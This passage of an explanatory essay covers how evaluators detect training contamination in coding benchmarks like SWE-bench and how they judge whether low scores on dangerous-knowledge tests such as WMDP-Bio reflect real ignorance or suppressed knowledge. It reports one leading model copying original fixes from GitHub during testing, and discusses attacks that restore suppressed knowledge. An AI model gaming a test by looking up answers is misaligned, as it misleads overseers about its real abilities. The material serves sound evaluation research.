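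OpenAI then looked for contamination directly. It gave GPT-5 each task's identifier, description, original fix and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out details of the task and could change its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information each answer contained. For the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the cases it published.

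OpenAI concluded that all three models had trained on at least some of the tasks or their fixes. It did not report how many tasks produced strong evidence, or try the same questioning on tasks too new for the models to have seen. Without that comparison, it is hard to know how often a model that is good at programming would guess an answer that looks memorized.

### A closer reading of the examples

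OpenAI published a transcript for each of the three models. The interpretation below is the author's, not OpenAI's, and is based on comparing each answer with the original fix to see which source could have supplied the details.

GPT-5.2 answered a question about Django, a framework for building websites. Django's login function was querying the database even when it had no username. The fix added a condition that stops the function if the username or password is missing. OpenAI says that GPT-5.2 reproduced the fix exactly, and the model did give the new condition word for word, including the password check, which the prompt had not mentioned.

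But GPT-5.2 put the condition before two lines that look for a missing username among the other login details. The real fix puts it after them. Some websites identify users by something other than a username, such as an email address, which reaches the function under another name. GPT-5.2's version would stop before finding it and reject those logins.

The model seems to have memorized the new line but not the whole fix. It could have learned that line from any later copy of Django, since later copies include the fix. Its answer also includes a line, `UserModel = get_user_model()`, that the original code does not have at that point. If an older version of Django has the line there, GPT-5.2 may have combined two versions. An evaluator could check this in the project's public history.

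Claude Opus 4.5 answered a question about Astropy, a collection of astronomy software. It named the right file and function and quoted a comment and four lines of code exactly. The fix deleted the comment and all four lines, although OpenAI describes the lines as the change that the fix introduced. A model could therefore have learned them from any copy of Astropy made while they were in the code.

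Claude was told in the prompt that the fix stopped a certain automatic conversion, and was asked which code had changed. A model that remembered the old code could have found the right lines from that description. So the answer is strong evidence that Claude trained on the repository (the project's stored code), but weak evidence that it trained on the fix or the benchmark.

Gemini 3 Flash received only a task identifier, `django__django-11099`, and a request for the text and the fix. It gave the right file and line numbers, and the right change in two places. This is the strongest of the three examples because the prompt contained no description that the model could have used to work out the answer.

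Even so, Gemini got the title slightly wrong, writing "UsernameValidator allows trailing newlines" instead of "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". The number in the identifier comes from the pull request, the page where a programmer proposed the fix. Gemini could have learned to connect the number with the code from a copy of that page. If the page or a related discussion uses Gemini's wording, it is a more likely source than the benchmark. If no source uses that wording, Gemini probably altered the title itself.

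OpenAI also published part of GPT-5.2's reasoning on another Django task. The tests required a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this option "maybe" around version 4.1 or 4.2. OpenAI attributes this to Django's release notes, which describe changes without containing their code. That would be secondary exposure, since the model could have learned the option's name without training on the fix or the benchmark.

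GPT-5.2's vague memory of a release note was more useful in the test than Claude's quotation, which was the most exact recall. The memory gave GPT-5.2 a name it needed to pass. The quotation would have given Claude little advantage, because the benchmark already supplies the old code.

### What happened with SWE-bench Pro

In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of tasks. The same questioning had found fewer and milder signs of contamination in those tasks, and no model had reproduced a complete fix.

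In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI later withdrew the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and a new audit found many of them faulty. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. After AI agents examined these, a researcher made the final judgement that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests too weak to catch incomplete ones.

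Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks and released the corrected test in October 2026 as *SWE-Bench Pro V2*. They also found that models could cheat by looking up answers during the test. One leading model had copied the original fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, it passed only 237 of those 351 tasks. An evaluator who compared only the finished code with the original fixes could have mistaken this copying for memory.

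Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks with internet access blocked. Better tests and blocked access make that score more trustworthy, but they cannot remove anything the model learned in training.

### A procedure for evaluators

These cases suggest an order of work for anyone checking a coding benchmark for contamination.

1. **Check the tests.** Someone who hasn't seen the original fix should be able to pass using only the description and the code. Dan and colleagues had a second engineer do this for the descriptions they repaired.
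2. **Prevent look-ups.** Epoch AI blocks network access and deletes the part of the project's history that contains the fix.
3. **Test the model's memory without the code.** The questioner should reveal the description gradually and record each correct detail that the prompt has not supplied. It is safer if the questioner does not know the answer.
4. **Repeat the memory test on new tasks.** Correct details about tasks that appeared after the model's training show how much it can guess.
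5. **Identify the kind of exposure.** The evaluator should compare each remembered detail with the old code, the fix, public discussion and the benchmark's own text.
6. **Compare scores on exposed and fresh tasks.** This shows whether the exposure helped.

The fourth step matters because a model can infer a lot from a description. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an experiment in which models named the right file for up to 76% of SWE-bench tasks, but also for up to 53% of tasks from outside the benchmark. More than half of the correct file names on SWE-bench might therefore not be evidence of contamination.

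Failing a memory test is also weak evidence that a model hasn't seen the questions. In *KMMMU* (2026), researchers gave models the start of Korean exam questions and asked them to continue. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Mini mostly refused, so the researchers could not tell whether these models had seen the questions.

For the fifth step, the most useful details are those that appear in only one kind of source.

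| Exposure | Good evidence | Innocent explanation to rule out | How it could affect the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository | Exact wording from the old code | The prompt contained the code | Helps the model find the right file |
| Fix | Arbitrary names or comments that the fix added | Any good programmer would write the same line | Can supply the solution |
| Discussion | The name or version of a new feature, without its code | The model guessed from the project's usual naming style | Can reveal requirements missing from the description |
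| Benchmark | Wording written specially for the benchmark | The questioner gave it away | Can supply both the task and the solution |

The last kind of exposure is hard to establish for SWE-bench Verified, because its task descriptions come from public problem reports. SWE-bench Pro includes requirements that people wrote for the benchmark, so a model that recites them is much more likely to have trained on the benchmark itself. With either benchmark, finding one kind of exposure does not rule out the others.

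The sixth step needs a control, since older tasks may simply be easier than new ones. An evaluator can use a second model of similar ability whose training ended before either set of tasks appeared:

estimated advantage = (exposed score − fresh score) − (control's score on the same exposed tasks − control's score on the same fresh tasks)

Suppose the tested model scores 80% on exposed tasks and 60% on fresh ones, while the control scores 70% and 62%. Judging by the control's scores, the exposed tasks seem to be 8 points easier, so exposure might explain the other 12 points of the tested model's 20-point gap.

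A simpler method is to remove suspect tasks and recalculate the score. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the ten leading entries on two leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, a related benchmark covering more programming languages, with larger falls on harder tasks. But if a check mainly flags tasks the model solved, removing them will lower the model's score even if it remembered nothing. The evaluator should therefore remove the same tasks for every model and compare scores on the remaining tasks with scores on fresh tasks of similar difficulty.

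Researchers can also compare how models do on altered tasks. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested four models' memory of SWE-bench Verified by revealing the task descriptions in stages. Each model showed signs of exposure to more than 65% of the tasks, and could recall specific parts of the fix or its tests for more than 18%. The researchers then disguised the repositories without changing how the programs behaved, by rewording the descriptions, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting some of it.

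The disguise lowered the models' scores by 6.0 to 14.4 points. On tasks that appeared after the models' release, it made the models take more steps but did not lower their success rate, so it did not simply make every task too hard. Renaming lowered scores more than any other single change, which suggests that the models relied on familiar names. The models could have learned those names from the repository, so the drop does not show that they had memorised the benchmark's fixes.

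Comparing successful solutions with the original fixes can reveal direct copying if the fixes are long enough to have distinctive wording. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between the two on a different set of coding tasks, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. The models could still have remembered an idea or a function name, and one such name was enough for GPT-5.2 to meet the `edit_only` requirement.

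Whether exposure makes a score misleading depends on what the evaluator wants to predict. A model that knows Django well is more useful to someone who works on Django, and its score may be a fair guide to that work. But the score would be a poor guide to how well the model can repair a company's private code, which it has never seen.

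## Using mistakes to judge tests of dangerous knowledge

Developers use tests of dangerous knowledge to help decide whether a model is safe to release. Low scores on these tests can mislead as well as high ones, because a model can fail a question even though it has stored the answer. On coding tests, the main worry is an undeserved high score.

As a harmless example, suppose a developer wants a model to know nothing about the real lighthouse in *The Salt Clerk*, and an evaluator asks the model how many steps the lighthouse has. The evaluator needs to tell five situations apart, because each calls for a different safeguard.

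| Situation | Lighthouse example | Suitable safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the fact | It makes up a number | Control what reaches the model through prompts and web searches |
| It learned the fact from accounts | The developer removed the keeper's manual, but a news article also says 186 | Widen the filter to cover such accounts |
| It learned the fact, and the developer suppressed it | It trained on the manual, and later training stopped it from giving the number | Keep the model's parameters private, or train a new model without the material |
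| It infers the fact | It divides the tower's height, 37.2 metres, by 20 centimetres per step | Monitor use and restrict access, since there is no one document to remove |
| It guesses from the form of the question | 186 is the only exact number among the options | Repair the test before changing the model |

Data filtering removes chosen material before training, so the model never learns it directly. Suppression changes a trained model so that it stops showing knowledge it may still have. Researchers often call such changes "unlearning", whether or not the knowledge is gone. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves the term "true forgetting" for a model that behaves like one trained from scratch without the material.

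### WMDP-Bio and its shortcuts

Many studies of these safeguards use WMDP-Bio, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions that Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. Publishing questions about how to make a weapon would be dangerous, so the set covers related but less sensitive knowledge. The researchers withheld 122 questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish. Two models scored about as well on those as on the public questions, both before and after suppression. This supports using the public questions as a substitute, but both sets were written the same way and may contain the same clues to the answers.

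Those clues are strong. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues found in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that always choosing the longest option gives a score of 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) found that options such as "All of the above" are usually right when they appear.

O'Brien and colleagues gave three models the four answer options without the question, and they chose correctly 50–55% of the time. At least one of the models probably hadn't memorized the test, because its training data reportedly ended before the test came out. All three were right on the same 405 of the 1,273 questions. If their successes had been independent, they would have shared only about 179 (0.547 × 0.514 × 0.501 × 1,273), so some questions are much easier to guess than others.

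The researchers removed the 405 questions to create a "robust" set of 868. This probably also removed some questions that test real knowledge. *BenchMarker* (2026) gives an example in which the options are styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it works out that the missing question is about recycling.

A second set, of 1,076 questions, uses a cloze test. The model sees the question but not the options, and the evaluator calculates how well it predicts each of the four answers. The best-predicted answer counts as the model's choice. The researchers left out 197 questions that do not work without visible options, such as those with "All of the above".

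The calculation has to allow for the length of each answer. Suppose a model gives the two tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.1 and 0.4, and the four tokens of a longer answer 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. The short answer has the higher total probability (0.04 against 0.009), partly because it has fewer tokens. Perplexity, which adjusts for length, is lower for the longer answer (about 3.2 against 5), so the longer answer ranks first.

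Llama 3.1 8B scored 72% on the full test and 46% on the cloze set. Guessing may not explain the whole difference, because recalling an answer is also harder than recognising it.

### Comparing filtered and suppressed models

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on all the data and others on filtered data. Their stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178 technical terms they had compiled. This removed about 8% of the documents in the main training data. A milder version used a classifier to put some of the removed documents back into the final stage of training. Neither filter noticeably lowered scores on unrelated subjects.

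| Training data | 405 guessable questions | 868 robust questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 73.3% | 43.2% | 36.3% |
| Milder filter | 56.8% | 33.9% | About chance (25%) |
| Stricter filter | 49.1% | 34.7% | About chance (25%) |

The filtered models fell to chance on the cloze questions but remained nine or ten points above it on the robust multiple-choice questions. Some clues probably survived in the answer options, because a question stayed in the robust set if even one of the three models had failed to guess its answer. The filtered models may also have inferred some answers from general biology, or learned them from passing mentions, since a document with only one listed term stayed in the training data. Giving the filtered models the options without the questions would show how much of their above-chance score comes from clues.

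Unfamiliarity with multiple-choice tests does not explain the lower scores of the filtered models. When the researchers trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions from other subjects, both improved by about two points on the robust set, so the gap between them barely changed.

The cloze result is better evidence of ignorance, but even the unfiltered model scored only 11 points above chance, so the test had little room to show a difference. With 1,076 questions, luck can move a score by about 2.6 points in either direction, so a model that knew 3% of the answers could score the same as one that knew none.

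For comparison, the researchers applied a suppression method called circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains small additions to the model that disrupt its internal response to selected biology documents while preserving its response to other text. The suppressed models scored slightly lower than the filtered ones on multiple-choice questions and slightly higher on cloze questions. An evaluator could not have told from these scores alone which models had never learned the material.

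The researchers trained both kinds of model further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to the test. The suppressed models' scores soon rose, but the filtered models' scores did not. If the articles had supplied the answers, the filtered models would probably have improved too. The suppressed models had evidently kept much of the knowledge, and many of their earlier mistakes were failures to recall it.

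The filtered models also lasted much longer than the suppressed ones against deliberate attempts to restore the knowledge, though no safeguard in the study, alone or combined with others, withstood every attempt. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the missing information may not be the only reason for this difference.

### Reading the answer from the prompt

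A model that never learned a fact can still use it if a user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on biology paper abstracts and told it to make each one easy for a non-expert who had the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering therefore offers little protection if a model can look up the missing facts.

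The models suppressed by circuit breaking did poorly even when given the abstract. A lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because the filtered models lacked the knowledge too and could still find the answer in the text. A model that fails to find a simple fact in a passage it is given, but only on one subject, has probably been suppressed. Other suppression methods may not cause this failure.

### False biology that raised scores

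O'Brien and colleagues also tried to strengthen the filter by teaching models false biology. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the papers in two ways, one with plausible errors and one with obvious nonsense about cell structures, and added the results to the final stage of training. On several measures, this raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them.

The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models more familiar with biological language, and so better at using clues in the test. Familiarity with the language might also explain why filtering lowered scores on the 405 guessable questions, which should not have happened if models answered them purely by length. But Claude was told to leave elementary biology unchanged in the plausible version, so some true background knowledge may have helped. If scores also rose when the models saw only the answer options, better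 guessing would be the more likely explanation.

The attempt may have failed to implant false beliefs because the errors were inconsistent with each other. Claude rewrote each paper separately, so one paper might contradict another. In Krestnikov's experiments with small models, errors that followed one consistent rule competed with the truth much better than random errors did.

The table combines these tests. The rows for learning from accounts and for inference are predictions, not experimental results.

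| Situation | Options without the question | Question without the options | After training on unrelated text | With the source in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never learned | Near chance | Near chance | No change | Usually right |
| Learned from accounts | Near chance | Right on facts that the accounts repeat | Little change | Usually right |
| Learned and suppressed | Near chance | Near chance | Scores rise | Often wrong, at least after circuit breaking |
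| Inferred | Sometimes right, if the options reveal the question | Right when the answer follows from general knowledge | Little change | Usually right |
| Guessed from the form | Above chance | Near chance | Little change | Usually right |

Most evidence on filtering comes from models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger models may learn more from the fragments a filter misses. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an early language model that showed some basic ability in French, although its training data seemed to contain none. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, which suits subjects like biology.

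### Does suppression leave recognisable wrong answers?

Some suppressed models make mistakes that an ignorant model probably would not. In an example from *ReLearn* (2025), a developer wants a model to forget a person's email address. When asked how fans can contact the person, a suppressed model might answer "at at.", while a model that had never seen the address should still give a sensible general reply. Suppression can also damage neighbouring knowledge. The method Li and colleagues introduced with WMDP sharply lowered scores on introductory virology, although the model retained general biology. But a broad filter could cause a similar gap, so poor virology scores alone do not indicate suppression.

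In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell suppressed models from their original versions, using the models' answers or internal activity. Accuracy exceeded 90% even on questions unrelated to the suppressed subject, where the traces were subtler. But an evaluator of dangerous knowledge needs to tell a suppressed model from one that never learned the subject, which may be harder.

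In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) made that comparison. Kaleem taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, then suppressed some of these facts by changing only the upper layers of each model. The lower layers were unchanged, so they still held the facts. Kaleem also trained models without those facts.

Counting wrong answers barely distinguished the suppressed models from the untaught ones (an AUC of 0.51–0.58, where 0.5 is chance). The probability of the right answer distinguished them much better. In GPT-2, an untaught model typically gave the correct city a probability of about 1 in 8,000 (a natural logarithm of −9). One suppressed model typically gave it about 1 in 1.4 trillion (−28), which is too low to be explained by the model never having been taught the answer.

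Part of that drop was general damage, because another suppression method also lowered the probability of the correct city for people no model had learned about. The evaluator therefore needs to compare results with control facts that no model learned, as well as with an untaught model. Kaleem's models had fewer than a billion parameters and each fact was a single word, so the method needs testing on larger models and more complicated knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtered and unfiltered models, which would make such a test possible for biology.

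Looking inside the model does not reliably show whether it is suppressing a fact or never learned it, either. For some suppression methods, Kaleem's probes found no more trace of the facts than in an untaught model, yet the suppressed models relearned the facts faster than untaught models learned them. In ten models, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, used internal activity to distinguish questions about Harry Potter from questions about invented authors. But famous and invented subjects differ in many ways, so this result does not show that the method can tell a suppressed fact from one the model never learned.

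Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* that suppressing knowledge might let someone infer which subjects the developer targeted, even if the model no longer gives the answers.

### A correct outline with wrong specifics

If a model describes a subject correctly in outline but gets the specifics wrong, it may have learned from news reports or summaries, which tend to leave the specifics out. This is plausible, but none of these studies tests it.

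Suppression can produce the same pattern. In *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), a suppressed model was asked about a person's parents. It gave the right number of biographical details and the right type of influence, but attached them to the wrong parent. An evaluator who took this mistake as a sign of secondary exposure would have looked for gaps in the data filter, even though the model had learned the facts and the developer had suppressed them.

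Researchers could test the hypothesis by training three matched models, one on a source, one on accounts of that source and one on neither. They would also need to suppress the subject in a copy of the first model. If the model trained on accounts gave correct outlines with wrong specifics much more often than all the others, that pattern would be useful evidence of how a model learned about a subject.

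### What troubleshooting tests add

WMDP-Bio mostly tests published facts. Laboratory work also requires knowing why an experiment has failed, and some of that knowledge seldom appears in papers. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers such practical problems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports results on 350 unpublished virology troubleshooting questions. Every model in the comparison scored above the human average of 40%.

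A model can sometimes solve a troubleshooting question from memory. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes ProtocolQA as a test that takes published laboratory instructions, changes or omits a step, and asks how to correct the resulting failure. Suppose the instructions for growing baker's yeast leave out the sugar. A model could notice this because it remembers the published version, or because it knows that yeast needs food. A model that restores the exact published amount more likely remembered the instructions, while one that suggests a workable substitute, such as honey, more likely reasoned from general knowledge.

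OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench uses instructions that are not available online, so a model is less able to answer from memory. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), it has three questions on each of 52 procedures that experts had carried out themselves, and it focuses on physical steps that people usually learn by practice. A correct answer is therefore better evidence of inference or practical knowledge than a correct answer about a published procedure.

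*BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can adapt a procedure. It uses 149 changes that scientists made to published instructions during real experiments in general biology. A model that only recites the published version will miss the change. Claude Opus 5 scored 59.2%, while the other eight models scored between 34.1% and 47.1%.

These tests can also mislead if an evaluator ignores what they leave out. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) excludes the 172 of 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test that need images. A low score on the remaining text questions would be little evidence of whether a model could interpret a photograph of a failed experiment. O'Brien and colleagues tested factual knowledge, so their results do not show how much filtering would lower troubleshooting scores.

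### Why a wrong answer is weak evidence of safety

Li and colleagues say that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with malicious use. That inference is reasonable unless the model's developer has tried to suppress the knowledge. Suppose a wrong answer has a probability of 0.99 if the model never learned a fact, and 0.90 if it has stored the fact but suppression usually hides it. One wrong answer then gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 in favour of ignorance. Ten wrong answers would add little, because the same suppression could hide all ten facts.

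A model that answers a question wrongly once may also have a substantial chance of answering it correctly on another try. If it gives the correct answer in 10% of its samples, someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance of seeing that answer at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), although they would have to recognise it as correct.

*Reasoning Model Unlearning* (2025) suppressed dangerous knowledge in a reasoning model and tested the model on WMDP. Its final answers no longer showed the knowledge, but its written reasoning sometimes still revealed sensitive information. An evaluator who scores only the final answers would miss these leaks.

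Low scores are more convincing evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge if the developer filtered the training data, the scores stay low when the model isn't shown answer options, and further training on unrelated text does not raise them. Even then, they are evidence only about what the model can recall, and a user might supply the missing facts in the prompt.
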